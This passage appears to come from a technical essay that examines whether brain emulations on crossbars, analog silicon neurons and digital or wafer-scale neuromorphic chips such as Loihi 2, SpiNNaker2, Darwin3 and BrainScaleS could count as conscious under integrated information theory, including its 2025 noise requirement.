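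A crossbar doesn't create feedback by itself. If one group of neurons drives the horizontal wires and another group reads the vertical ones, influence runs one way. To form loops, the receiving neurons must also drive horizontal wires, in the same crossbar or in another one that leads back to the first group.

A single crossbar could not hold the whole cortex. With 16 billion wires in each direction, it would have 2.6 × 10²⁰ crossings, of which the brain's synapses would use about one in 1.7 million. Engineers could instead build 1.6 million crossbars with 10,000 neurons each. Together these would have 160 trillion crossings, close to the number of synapses in the cortex, but they would be 1.6 million separate systems unless engineers added private wires for the long-range connections.

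Stacking chips in layers makes room for some of these wires. The cortex has an area of roughly 2,000 square centimetres, so each square millimetre of its surface covers about 80,000 neurons and 750 million synapses. The densest bonding methods can place vertical wires about a micrometre apart, or a million per square millimetre. At the cortex's density, that would be about 12 wires per neuron, which is far too few to give every synapse its own vertical wire but enough to give each neuron a dedicated wire to each of several other layers, where the wire could branch through a crossbar.

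Stacking helps only if designers use the vertical wires in this way. In most stacked processors, these wires connect logic to memory, and the same wires carry data for whichever task the processor is running.

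## Analog circuits and the need for noise

The currents in a crossbar add up without any circuit calculating the sum, and engineers can build a whole artificial neuron on the same principle. Under IIT, such an analog circuit's resemblance to a nerve cell has no bearing on whether it is conscious. But a 2025 revision of the theory made some randomness a condition of consciousness, and analog circuits are naturally noisy, whereas digital ones suppress noise.

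### How a silicon neuron works

The first well-known circuit of this kind came from Mahowald and Douglas (1991), in *A silicon neuron*. It imitates the ion currents that produce a nerve impulse. A nerve cell's membrane stores charge as a capacitor does, and its ion channels let charge through. In a simple model, the voltage V across the membrane follows this equation:

C × dV/dt = g_Na × (E_Na − V) + g_K × (E_K − V) + g_L × (E_L − V) + I

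C is the membrane's capacitance, and dV/dt is the rate at which the voltage changes. Each g measures how easily one kind of current passes (sodium, potassium or a general leak), and each E is the voltage towards which that current pulls the cell. I is the input from synapses. The values of g for sodium and potassium depend on the voltage, which is how a spike arises:

1. Input raises the voltage.
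2. Sodium channels open and raise it further, which opens more of them.
3. After a short delay the sodium channels shut, and potassium channels open and pull the voltage back down.
4. The potassium channels close, and the cell can fire again.

A digital neuron calculates each new voltage from this equation. In the silicon neuron, currents from several transistors meet on a wire attached to a capacitor, and the capacitor's voltage rises or falls depending on their total. Mahowald and Douglas explain that this works because similar physics governs conduction in silicon and in membranes. At low voltages, a transistor's current grows exponentially with the voltage that controls it, and the opening of ion channels depends on voltage in much the same way. Their circuit ran in real time and used little power.

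It also took up space. An early version with eight inputs, which the technical report *Silicon Neuron* describes, was about 330 microns square. At that size, 16 billion neurons would cover some 1,700 square metres, and each would have only eight inputs instead of 9,000. Many later designs leave out the separate ion currents and keep only a capacitor, a threshold and a reset. This simplification is acceptable under IIT as long as the circuit still responds with the right probabilities.

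### Continuous voltages and two-state units

In IIT, only the transition probability matrix (TPM) matters, so an analog silicon neuron's advantages over a digital one are practical. Each circuit usually emulates only one neuron, and its feedback is physical because the voltage and the sodium current change each other.

An analog circuit's continuous voltage is a difficulty because IIT's units have two states. Defenders of IIT treat discrete units as a matter of principle, not just a simplification. They hold that physics should reduce to what an experimenter can set and observe, so an analyst would have to divide continuous processes into steps.

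Barrett and Mediano (2019) argued in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined* that this can't be done for physical systems in general. They made three objections to the 2014 version of IIT, one of which no longer applies. It was that the 2014 version needed a measure of distance between states, which they considered arbitrary. The 2023 version instead compares probabilities of a single state. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues maintain that the other two objections still apply.

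IIT's formulas give every possible state equal weight. Nobody can spread equal weight over a quantity without limits, and a neuron's membrane voltage has no precise limits. A chip's voltages are easier to handle because its power supply keeps them within a known range, but the analyst still has to decide whether to weight voltages or currents equally. Suppose a transistor's current rises exponentially, by a factor of a thousand, over its voltage range. A threshold in the middle of the voltage range would put half the states on each side if voltages are weighted equally, but 3% below and 97% above if currents are. The two choices would therefore give different transition probability matrices (TPMs).

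The other objection concerns memory. Barrett and Mediano imagine a quantity that moves up or down by one at random at every step, and a unit that is ON whenever the quantity is above a threshold. The chance that the unit stays ON depends on how far the quantity is above the threshold, which can't be determined from the unit's state. Averaging over the possible distances doesn't help, since there are infinitely many. They point out that brain activity has memory at many levels, from currents in single channels to brain waves. IIT has to compare every grain, so a single grain with this problem leaves Φ undefined.

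A silicon neuron has memory too, because its next spike depends on the charge already on its capacitor. In such cases, *Intrinsic units* gives equal weight to the hidden states within a macro state. This works if engineers can describe the circuit as a finite list of hidden states without further memory. For a continuous voltage they would have to choose the list themselves, and the result might depend on their choice.

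A deeper version of the complaint is that fundamental physics describes continuous fields, not discrete units. Adam Barrett has proposed rewriting IIT for the electromagnetic field, with neurons shaping the field. According to *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality*, Tononi and Koch (2016), in *A reply to Barrett (2016)*, conceded that Φ would tend to infinity in a continuous field, but suggested that space and time may not be continuous at the smallest scale. *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* adds that Tononi and Koch did not accept Barrett's electromagnetic proposal, and expresses doubt that physics at that scale matters to experience. If Barrett's proposal were right, the neuron machine might have to reproduce the brain's electromagnetic field as well as its TPM, which would be much harder.

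### Differentiation and specification

Noise can only reduce a system's intrinsic information under the 2023 rules. Marshall and colleagues give an example in which making one unit less reliable lowers the figure for the whole system. Mayner and colleagues changed this in an October 2025 preprint, which *Entropy* published in April 2026.

They begin with a single unit that copies its own state without error. An experimenter can set it to ON or OFF and see that it keeps either state. But if the unit is ON and nobody interferes, it has been ON and will stay ON, so it has no alternatives. In their words, "there is no difference to be made". They conclude that a system must have more than one possible next state and must favour one of them.

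They measure the two requirements separately. For a present state s and its effect state e:

intrinsic differentiation = −log₂ p(e | s)

intrinsic specification = p(e | s) × log₂ [ p(e | s) / p(e) ]

Here p(e | s) is the probability that s leads to e, and p(e) is the chance level. Intrinsic information is the smaller of the two results. The same calculation for the cause state gives another pair, and φ_s can't exceed the smallest of the four numbers. A fully deterministic system has p(e | s) = 1, so its differentiation and φ_s are both zero.

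For a single unit that keeps its state with probability p, specification is p × log₂(2p) and differentiation is −log₂ p.

| Probability of keeping its state | Specification | Differentiation | φ_s (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| 0.744 | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.427 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The best unit is wrong about a quarter of the time, an error rate that would be unacceptable in an ordinary computer. The same formulas give a best accuracy of about 77% per unit for the two-unit copying loop, with a φ_s of about 0.75 ibits.

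Mayner and colleagues connect their result with the view that the brain operates between rigid order and randomness. The argument from the single unit is less convincing. IIT counts a silent neuron because it could fire, and it fills in the TPM by imagining that someone forces the system into states it might never reach on its own. The perfect copier could also be OFF in that sense. The revision therefore uses forced alternatives to work out what a system specifies, but not as evidence that the system has alternatives of its own.

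### A perfect ring, and the same ring with errors

The two versions differ most over perfect digital logic. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, studied rings of gates in which each gate turns ON if an odd number of gates among itself and the next two around the ring were ON. Mayeux proved that under the 2023 rules, any such ring is a complex if it has at least eight gates and the number of gates isn't a multiple of three. The whole ring always has a φ_s of at least 4 ibits, and every smaller set of its gates has less. With all its gates ON, a ring of 20 has a Φ of more than 26 million, and a ring of 40 has at least 1.8 × 10⁴⁶.

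Since these gates never make errors, the revised φ_s is zero for the ring and for every part of it. A one-to-one digital copy of a brain would meet the same fate if its circuits were perfectly reliable. It could pass the 2023 test as one large complex and fail the revised test completely. (It could also match the brain's TPM only if the brain itself were deterministic.)

The change also affects the best evidence against consciousness in ordinary computers. The four gates that Findlay and colleagues simulated on a toy computer were deterministic, and so was their Rule 110 target. Under the revised measure neither is a complex any more, so the contrast between an integrated target and a fragmented computer disappears.

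But the value is exactly zero only if the gates never make errors. If each gate in Mayeux's ring of 20 made one random error per million updates, the ring's differentiation would be about 0.00003 ibits, and φ_s would have the same value. Any smaller set of gates would have a lower value, because it would have fewer gates that could make errors, so the ring would be a complex again. Its Φ would hardly change, since the revision applies to φ_s and not to the distinctions and relations that make up Φ. The contrast in the toy computer study would probably also return if the targets' gates made occasional errors.

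Real chips always make some errors, so the revised measure never gives them exactly zero for lack of noise alone. Whether the theory counts them as conscious then depends on how their small φ_s compares with that of overlapping sets.

### How much noise a machine needs

Suppose each of n units independently ends up in an unexpected state with probability ε. Differentiation is then −n × log₂(1 − ε), which is about 1.44 × n × ε when ε is small. Specification is at most n × (1 − ε)ⁿ, because all n units have to reach their expected states together. The table applies these formulas to a copy of the cortex that has 16 billion units and updates every tenth of a second. Its values are calculated from assumed error rates and are not published results.

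| Hardware | Errors per unit per update | Unexpected states per update | Differentiation (ibits) | Upper limit on specification (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital memory cells | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Almost none | 0.0000007 | 16 billion |
| Best balance | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 20 | 29 | 29 |
| Analog, thermal noise only | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 800,000 | 1.2 million | Practically zero |
| Very noisy analog | 10⁻² | 160 million | 230 million | Practically zero |

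The digital figure assumes one bit per neuron and 1,000 random errors per million bits per billion hours, a typical order of magnitude for radiation-induced memory errors. The thermal figure assumes that each neuron stores its voltage on a one-picofarad capacitor. At room temperature, thermal noise makes this voltage fluctuate by about 64 microvolts. If the voltage is equally likely to be anywhere in a one-volt range when the circuit compares it with the threshold, the noise changes the outcome about once in 20,000 updates.

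Ordinary digital logic has far too little noise for a high φ_s, but even a quiet analog circuit has far too much. With 800,000 unexpected states at every update, the chance that the whole system reaches its expected state is about 1 in 10³⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰. The 2023 measure multiplies by the same probability, so it also gives practically zero. Any small loop of neurons would then have a higher φ_s than the whole, so the machine would break up into small complexes.

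Mayner and colleagues show this kind of break-up on a small scale. They varied a parameter, K, in a six-unit network from Albantakis and colleagues. The units become more predictable as K rises. All six form one complex when K is above about 0.775, but the network splits into pairs below that value. The new requirement doesn't cause the split, because differentiation limits φ_s only when K is above about 2.8. φ_s is highest at intermediate values of K, where the units are neither too noisy nor too predictable.

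The brain has the same problem. Cortical neurons surely make more than one error in a billion updates, and many of their synapses often fail to pass on a spike. If the brain's units are single neurons and the main complex includes billions of them, it is hard to see how the φ_s of that complex could exceed that of smaller groups. A perfect silicon copy would have this problem too. It doesn't show up in IIT's published examples because they have too few units.

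Larger units might solve this problem. If the units are minicolumns of about a hundred neurons, the cortex has only about 160 million of them, and the best balance is about one error per ten million updates for each. That is still very reliable, but a minicolumn can be much more reliable than its individual neurons if it averages over many of them. A smaller complex might also work, but at an error rate of 1% per unit, specification would start to fall below differentiation once the complex had more than a few hundred units.

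The digital copy's φ_s of less than a millionth of an ibit might be higher than that of any smaller set of its neurons, as with Mayeux's ring, but a set that includes something noisier could easily have a higher φ_s. For example, if a temperature sensor on the chip and one neuron circuit each shifted the other's probabilities by even a few parts in a million, the pair could have a higher φ_s than the entire copy. The copy would then no longer be a complex, although its behaviour would be the same. Engineers could reduce this risk by adding a little noise to every neuron circuit or by shielding the copy from noisy components nearby.

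### Where the randomness can come from

A random-number program would be the obvious way to add noise to a digital chip, but under IIT, the effect of its output would depend on where the program ran. Its numbers look random but follow exactly from its stored state. If it runs on a separate circuit, that circuit is background, which the analyst holds in its present state. The next number is then already fixed and adds no differentiation. A single generator that served many neurons would also violate the rule against shared parts.

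A generator inside each neuron's unit is more promising because of how IIT treats coarse grains. Mayner and colleagues write that a macro unit can have a rich range of alternatives even if its parts are nearly deterministic. This variety comes from randomness in the parts, from fluctuations in the surroundings that reach the unit during a long update, and from uncertainty about the unit's exact internal state, since many arrangements of its parts count as the same macro state.

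Hidden memory is enough to produce the last kind. For example, the OFF neuron has one bit of memory that records whether it is rested or tired. Even if every gate works perfectly, so that a rested neuron always fires when it receives an input, the rested and tired conditions count equally. At the macro grain, the neuron therefore fires with probability 0.5, and its differentiation is a full ibit. A generator's state, stored inside the unit, could have a similar effect.

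Under the revised measure, hidden states can't help a perfectly deterministic chip, because perfect parts always have a φ_s of zero and so fail the test for a macro unit. Parts with a tiny error rate might pass, and the hidden states could then supply the rest of the differentiation. This is an inference from the two sets of rules, but it fits the word "nearly" in the published claim.

Coarse units can still have a lower φ_s than their parts, as happened with the two imperfect AND gates. The same could happen in a digital neuron, because digital gates restore weak or noisy signals to clean ON and OFF levels, so most of the noise in the transistors never reaches the neuron's output. The engineer therefore wants noise that affects whether the neuron fires. In an analog neuron, thermal fluctuations provide this noise by acting directly on the voltage that determines firing. A digital neuron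 would need a physical noise source feeding its threshold, such as a circuit that amplifies thermal noise.

### Chips that engineers have verified

*The case for neurons* (Kleiner and Ludwig, 2024) makes a separate argument against reliable processors. It depends on whether consciousness is "dynamically relevant", meaning that a conscious system develops differently over time from the way a theory without consciousness would predict. Kleiner and Ludwig use the analogy of a car, where a heavy load in the boot is dynamically relevant because it changes how the car moves, but the colour of the seats is not.

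Chip makers use simulations and formal proofs before manufacture, and tests on the finished silicon afterwards, to check that a processor carries out its instructions exactly. They treat anything that would make the chip depart from its specification, such as electrons tunnelling through a barrier, as a fault to remove or correct. Kleiner and Ludwig argue that if consciousness makes a difference to what a system does, this process removes the difference. No AI system on such a processor could then be conscious, and by the same reasoning neither could a brain emulation.

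The argument doesn't depend on determinism, because in their view a deterministic system could be conscious if consciousness helped determine what the system did. They expect the effects of consciousness to be systematic, so random errors that slip through the checks wouldn't help much. They are also sceptical about processors that use chance by design, because consciousness could influence which outcome occurred on a given occasion but couldn't change the probabilities. So they would probably find the noise that satisfies the revised IIT insufficient.

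A defender of IIT probably cannot use Kleiner and Ludwig's theorem. Kleiner and Ludwig acknowledge that IIT's mathematics takes a system's physical behaviour as given and adds nothing to it, so consciousness is not dynamically relevant in the formulas. They think it should be, because IIT holds that experience is what fundamentally exists, and they suggest revising the mathematics. A greater obstacle is their definition of a conscious AI system, which makes the system's consciousness depend only on facts at the level of the computation or above. IIT denies this, because it holds that two machines running the same program can differ in whether they are conscious.

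Even if consciousness is dynamically relevant, the neuron machine might escape the argument, because its specification would be the brain's own TPM. If consciousness affects how neurons respond, careful measurements of the neurons would already include the effect, and engineers who tested the machine against those measurements would preserve it. Kleiner and Ludwig limit their theorem to verified processors, whose specifications come from a theory of computation that leaves consciousness out.

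Quantum hardware offers true randomness instead of computed pseudorandomness, at least on interpretations of quantum mechanics in which a measurement makes one of several possible outcomes real. Mayner and colleagues cite such "collapse" theories as the clearest source of differentiation at the finest grain. This doesn't mean an emulation needs a quantum computer. Between measurements, a quantum computer's state changes deterministically, and IIT researchers have only begun to adapt the theory's formulas to quantum systems. Kleiner and Ludwig think verification would probably rule out consciousness in quantum computers too, unless consciousness is related to measurement. For the neuron machine, a quantum process would be useful mainly as a source of noise, and ordinary thermal noise would serve the same purpose if it counts as intrinsic to the units under IIT.

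## Digital spiking chips

The largest neuromorphic machines are digital, and their makers rate them by number of neurons. Intel's Hala Point has 1.15 billion, and Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey has more than 2 billion. The human cortex has about 16 billion, so eight Darwin Monkeys would match it by this count.

Under IIT, the count that matters is of physical units, which are far fewer than the simulated neurons. Each machine consists of many cores, small processors with their own memory, and each core updates hundreds or thousands of simulated neurons in turn. Nobody has published a calculation of integrated information for any of these chips, so the verdicts that follow are inferred from the makers' descriptions and IIT's rules.

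### TrueNorth and Darwin3

IBM's TrueNorth (2014) is the simplest example of the common design. Each chip has 4,096 cores. *Spiking Optical Flow for Event-based Sensors Using IBM's TrueNorth Neurosynaptic System* (2017) describes a core as having 256 input lines, 256 neurons and a table of 256 × 256 synapses. When a spike arrives on an input line, the core finds the neurons connected to that line and adds a weight to each one's stored voltage. Every neuron then leaks a little voltage, and any neuron above its threshold sends a spike to an input line on the same core or another one.

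A single circuit does this arithmetic for the whole core. According to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019), it handles up to 256 neurons in turn, while their states are stored in the core's memory. Engineers call the synapse table a crossbar, but it consists of stored bits, not devices that pass current between wires. Much of the chip works without a clock, though a global signal starts each time step, a thousand times a second, as *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) reports.

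Zhejiang University's Darwin3 has fewer but larger cores, 575 to a chip. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Darwin3*, state plainly that each core divides its time among 1 to 4,096 "logical neurons", depending on how the user configures it. A spike takes the following path:

1. A packet reaches the core, which looks up the packet's index in a table to find the target neuron and the weight.
2. The core adds the weight to that neuron's stored input.
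3. When the global time step advances, the core loads each neuron's state in turn, runs a short program on it and writes the result back.
4. If a neuron fires, the core looks up where its spikes should go and hands a new packet to a router.
5. Routers pass the packet across the chip until it reaches the target core.

Ma and colleagues count four clock cycles of calculation per time step for a simple neuron, which take 12 nanoseconds at the chip's 333 MHz. If a time step lasts a millisecond, the circuit works on any particular neuron for about 0.001% of the time, and the neuron is a set of numbers in memory for the rest.

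In *DarwinWafer*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) later mounted 64 Darwin3 chips on a single silicon wafer, where one master controller coordinates the time steps. This shortened the paths between chips but left the sharing within each core unchanged.

### Loihi 2

According to *Efficient Video and Audio processing with Loihi 2* (2023), Intel's Loihi 2 chip has 126 or 128 cores, depending on the revision. Each core can hold up to 8,192 neurons. *Event-driven Robust Fitting on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) describes how a core processes a spike. A synapse block multiplies the incoming spike by stored weights and adds the results to the target neurons' inputs. A neuron block then runs each neuron's program and sends a 24-bit message whenever a neuron spikes.

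The messages travel over a grid of routers, each serving four cores. Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha (2026), in *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2*, explain that a message moves horizontally to its target's column and then vertically to the target. The route depends on where the software has placed the neurons. They ran the same network with its cores in several layouts and found that an X-shaped layout caused the least congestion. Changing the layout changed the physical paths but not the connections between the simulated neurons.

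Timcheck and colleagues also measured how long a core takes to update its neurons. They loaded one core with thousands of neurons that never fired, so it did almost nothing except update them. With many neurons, the time per step grew in proportion to their number. If each neuron had its own circuit, updating 4,000 neurons would take no longer than updating one.

The cores have no common clock, but a barrier synchronizes them. *Neuromorphic Nearest-Neighbor Search Using Intel's Pohoiki Springs* (2020) describes this barrier in the first-generation Loihi. Each core signals its neighbours when it has finished a time step, and the step ends only when the whole machine is ready. The barrier therefore depends on the cores it controls, unlike a clock.

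### SpiNNaker and SpiNNaker2

SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, has no neuron circuits at all. It simulates neurons in software on ARM processors, a type that most phones also use. Each chip has 18 of these processors and one router, according to *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019). The newer SpiNNaker2, which Manchester developed with the Technical University of Dresden, has 152 per chip. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026), in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, describe what happens in each time step:

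1. A timer switches on all the cores together, typically every millisecond.
2. Each core works through the spikes that arrived during the previous step, looking up their target neurons and adding the weights to the stored inputs.
3. The core then updates its neurons.
4. For every neuron that fires, the core sends a packet with a 32-bit label to the chip's event router.
5. The router compares the label with its table of about 16,000 entries and sends copies to the right cores and neighbouring chips.

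A chip can simulate more than 150,000 neurons in this way, or about 1,000 per core. Unlike Loihi 2, it doesn't wait for slow cores, so an overloaded core can fall out of phase with the others.

The same processors also run ordinary AI models, with one core distributing work to up to 151 others. This flexibility, which Scholze and colleagues present as an advantage, is a bad sign for an emulation under IIT because the physical circuits stay the same whatever the chip runs.

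SpiNNaker2 is now a commercial product, sold by the Dresden company Sparxity, which was called SpiNNcloud until October 2026. The company says it has built 70,000 chips and deployed 12 racks (Peddie, 2026, *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems*).

### A billion stored states

Each machine has far more neurons than cores. In the table below, the core totals for Hala Point and Darwin Monkey and the neuron total for SpiNNaker2 are calculated from the makers' figures.

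| Machine | Neurons per core | Cores per chip | Total cores | Total neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth, one chip | 256 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1 million |
| SpiNNaker, 57,600 chips | About 1,000 | 18 | 1.04 million | About 1 billion |
| Hala Point, 1,152 Loihi 2 chips | Up to 8,192 | 126 or 128 | About 140,000 | 1.15 billion |
| Darwin Monkey, 960 Darwin3 chips | Up to 4,096 | 575 | 552,000 | Over 2 billion |
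| SpiNNaker2, large-scale design | About 1,000 | 152 | 5 million | About 5 billion |

The SpiNNaker total comes from *Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers* (2024), the Darwin Monkey total from insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025), and the SpiNNaker2 core count from *SpiNNaker2* (2024).

On these machines, "a billion neurons" means enough memory to store the states of a billion neurons. Ma and colleagues decline to compare Darwin3's neuron count with SpiNNaker's because SpiNNaker's depends on how much memory its builders attach. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) explains that users can give each neuron on Loihi 2 more memory, which leaves room for fewer neurons per core. This changes the neuron count without adding or removing any circuits.

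Makers often stress that their chips keep memory beside the processor. In *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*, Oliver Rhodes, who works on neuromorphic computing at Manchester, told Scallan (2026) that an ordinary computer moves data back and forth between its memory and its processor, whereas the brain stores information in its connections. Keeping data close to where the chip uses it saves a lot of energy and replaces one long path serving the whole machine with many short ones.

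Placing memory close to the processor does not stop neurons from sharing hardware, because one neuron can affect another on the same core only through logic that serves every neuron on that core. This breaks IIT's rule against shared parts, even though the two neurons' voltages may be stored only a few thousandths of a millimetre apart.

### A fly on twelve chips

In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran a model of an adult fruit fly's whole brain on Loihi 2. The fly's wiring diagram has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They merged synapses that linked the same two neurons, which left 15 million connections. Each model neuron is simple, with two changing quantities, a voltage and an input level. The model doesn't learn, and it fits on 12 chips, using 1,440 cores.

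To test it, Wang and colleagues stimulated about 20 neurons that respond to sugar and compared firing rates across the brain with those in a conventional simulation. The rates mostly agreed over ten trials. They traced the remaining differences to two simplifications, a cap on the strongest weights and a different way of delivering the sugar signal. Loihi 2 simulated one second of the fly's brain activity in 54 milliseconds, compared with 4.4 seconds for the conventional simulation.

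This shows that the chips can run the model accurately, at least for this stimulus. Only about 0.3% of the neurons fired, and the comparison was with another simulation, not a living fly. Regardless of accuracy, whether the chips are conscious under IIT depends on what the physical parts of the 1,440 cores do.

Each core held about 96 neurons on average, far fewer than the maximum of 8,192, because a brain's connections take up so much memory. The software filled the cores in order of the neurons' index numbers, moving to the next core when one ran out of room. Which neurons shared a circuit therefore depended on their index numbers and the size of their tables, not on how they interact in the fly.

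The synapses also shared hardware. If several neurons connect to the same target with the same weight, one stored entry can serve them all. The fly neuron with the most inputs has 10,356, but with this method no neuron needed more than 165 entries. So thousands of synapses that are physically separate in the fly have no separate counterparts on the chip.

Wang and colleagues also tried another way of storing the connections. It used 20 chips and 2,400 cores, and they capped how many inputs the most connected neurons could receive. The two versions simulate almost the same fly, but they spread its neurons over different circuits and send its spikes along different routes. A functionalist would consider them two copies of one brain model, whereas IIT treats them as two different physical systems. Neither has the fly's causal structure.

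An IIT analyst would look for complexes among these hardware parts. The most likely ones are small, such as single memory cells and handshake loops, though a whole core or a group of routers might also qualify. This is a guess based on how the 117-unit toy computer broke up into smaller complexes, and a real analysis could find something larger. A complex with one unit for each fly neuron would be surprising, though.

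Engineers are still finding ways to fit more neurons onto less hardware. *FPGAFly* (2026) puts a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons on one FPGA, a chip whose logic users can reconfigure. This helps neuroscientists who want fast simulations, but under IIT, an emulation with more hardware for each neuron would be a better candidate for consciousness.

### Scores on five requirements

The table scores the chips as people normally use them, with many neurons on each core. All the scores are inferences.

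| Requirement | TrueNorth | Loihi 2 | SpiNNaker and SpiNNaker2 | Darwin3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dedicated circuit for each neuron | No | No | No | No |
| Direct physical connections | No | No | No | No |
| Physical feedback | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| No dominating shared path or clock | No: routers and a global signal | No: routers, though the barrier is better than a clock | No: one router for each chip | No: routers and a global time step |
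| Noise within the system | Very little | Very little | Slightly more in SpiNNaker2 | Very little |

Feedback is rated "partly" because cores can affect each other in both directions through the routers, so a chip as a whole could have a φ_s above zero. But two neurons on the same core have no physical loop of their own.

The noise scores are low because all these chips are digital. Loihi 2 has a pseudorandom-number generator in each core, which Wang and colleagues used to drive the sugar neurons. SpiNNaker2 also has one true random-number generator per chip, which uses small timing variations between clock circuits. Both kinds serve many neurons, so neither supplies noise within a single neuron's unit. Timing differences could also affect the neurons on SpiNNaker2 if an overloaded core fell out of phase, and Scholze and colleagues warn that runs may then not be exactly reproducible. The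 barrier on Loihi 2 is meant to prevent this.

The first, second and fourth rows depend heavily on the rule against shared parts. Without that rule, stored neurons might count as units over a full time step in both neuromorphic chips and ordinary processors, so neuromorphic chips would have no special advantage.

### The case for these chips over ordinary processors

Even under the present rules, these chips have some advantages over ordinary processors. A core that simulates 96 fly neurons is shared by far fewer neurons than a processor that simulates all 140,000. The neurons also stay in one place. Wang and colleagues point out that neuromorphic systems lay out the whole network in hardware before the run, whereas a graphics processor fetches parts of the model during the run. For similar reasons, Shiller expects neuromorphic techniques to make AI systems more enbrained.

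The influences between cores can also resemble those between groups of neurons. If neurons on core A excite neurons on core B and get signals back, the two cores physically affect each other. In the fly emulation the groups were arbitrary, but engineers could assign a real anatomical group to each core.

This would matter most if the brain's units were minicolumns of roughly a hundred neurons, because each core could then represent one minicolumn. The fly emulation already had about that many neurons on each core. A human cortex would need about 160 million cores, or about 290 Darwin Monkeys. Each core would still have to pass IIT's test for a single unit, and nobody has checked whether one could.

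If the units are single neurons, users could put one neuron on each core, the lowest setting that Darwin3 allows, so that the core's logic serves only that neuron. The 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would fit on about 6,800 Darwin3 chips at full capacity, but with one neuron per core they would need 28 million chips, or about a hectare of silicon.

A fly brain is more practical to emulate, since Hala Point has roughly one core per fly neuron. Nobody appears to have tried giving each neuron its own core, and the connection tables might not fit without changes. If it worked, the emulation would meet the requirement for dedicated circuits, but the routers would still prevent the neurons from forming one complex under the rule against shared parts.

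Removing the routers would require a separate path for each connection, about 15 million for the fly. A worm would be much easier, because *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons and roughly 6,700 synapses. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes an emulation of its nervous system on Intel's Loihi 2 chip. With one neuron per core, the worm would fit on three of these chips. A custom chip could give each neuron its own circuit and each synapse its own wire.

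## Analog, memristive and wafer-scale systems

Loihi 2 runs thousands of neurons through one circuit in turn, but an analog chip can't. Each neuron's voltage sits on a capacitor and keeps changing, so the chip can't store it and load another. *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (Heinemann and Schemmel, 2026) treats this as a drawback, because the network can't have more neurons than the hardware has circuits. Under IIT it is an advantage, since every emulated neuron has its own circuit.

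Most of these chips, however, connect their neurons by turning spikes into digital addresses and sending them over shared wires, an arrangement that *Spiking Neural Network Integrated Circuits* (2022) calls a standard choice. A loop between two analog neurons therefore runs through digital equipment, and whether the hardware qualifies under integrated information theory depends largely on how many other neurons share it. The verdicts that follow are inferences from the hardware's design.

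### BrainScaleS-1

Heidelberg University and the Dresden University of Technology developed BrainScaleS-1, an uncut silicon wafer 20 centimetres across. *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (Schmidt, Montes and colleagues, 2023) describes the wafer's 384 chips, each with 512 analog neuron circuits. The circuits run about 10,000 times faster than living neurons, which does not rule out consciousness under IIT.

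Each synapse also has its own circuit, which stores a 4-bit weight and converts it into a pulse of current. Vogginger and Mayr (2026), in *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System*, trace a spike from one neuron to another:

1. The neuron fires, and an encoder that serves 64 neuron circuits gives the spike a 6-bit address.
2. A tree of merging circuits passes the address to a horizontal line.
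3. Switches, which software sets before the run, connect that line to vertical lines. Repeaters refresh the signal at each chip's border.
4. On the target chip, a driver checks two bits of the address and the synapses check the other four.
5. Every synapse with a matching address sends a pulse of current into its neuron.

If neurons A and B excite each other, the signals in both directions are digital from the encoder to the synapse. A shares its encoder and line with up to 63 other neurons, which disqualifies the arrangement under IIT's rule against shared parts.

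Unlike the lines in a general router, though, each line has a fixed route and a fixed group of senders, which users choose. The design seems to allow two arrangements that would satisfy the rule, although neither is a published proposal.

One option is to give every neuron its own outgoing line, like an axon. Users can already join up to 64 neuron circuits into one large neuron with more than 14,000 synapses. If they did this behind every encoder, each chip would have eight neurons, each with its own encoder and outgoing line. The wafer would then hold 3,072 neurons instead of nearly 200,000. Each chip can take input from at most 224 lines, so its eight neurons could receive signals from at most 224 different neurons in total.

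Vogginger and Mayr consider a layout with 118 neurons per chip, which send their spikes over two lines. This layout would work if the brain's units are minicolumns of roughly a hundred neurons and each chip passes IIT's test for a single unit. Each chip would emulate one minicolumn, so neither line would carry signals for more than one unit. A wafer would hold 384 minicolumns, and a human cortex would need about 417,000 wafers.

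An emulation too large for one wafer would also have to send spikes between wafers. *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) describes the existing off-wafer connection as a synchronous packet network, which would bring back the shared paths that a careful layout had removed.

A network can lose connections when it is mapped onto hardware, even on a single wafer. Only one in eight of the possible switches between lines and synapse drivers exists, so the mapping software sometimes finds no free route. In Vogginger and Mayr's tests with random networks where each neuron had a 1% chance of connecting to any other, the software began to lose synapses at about 6,000 neurons and lost more than 10% at 10,000. With a 5% chance, it lost more than a quarter at that size. An emulation missing a tenth of its synapses might still behave plausibly, but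 its transition probability matrix (TPM) would differ from the brain's.

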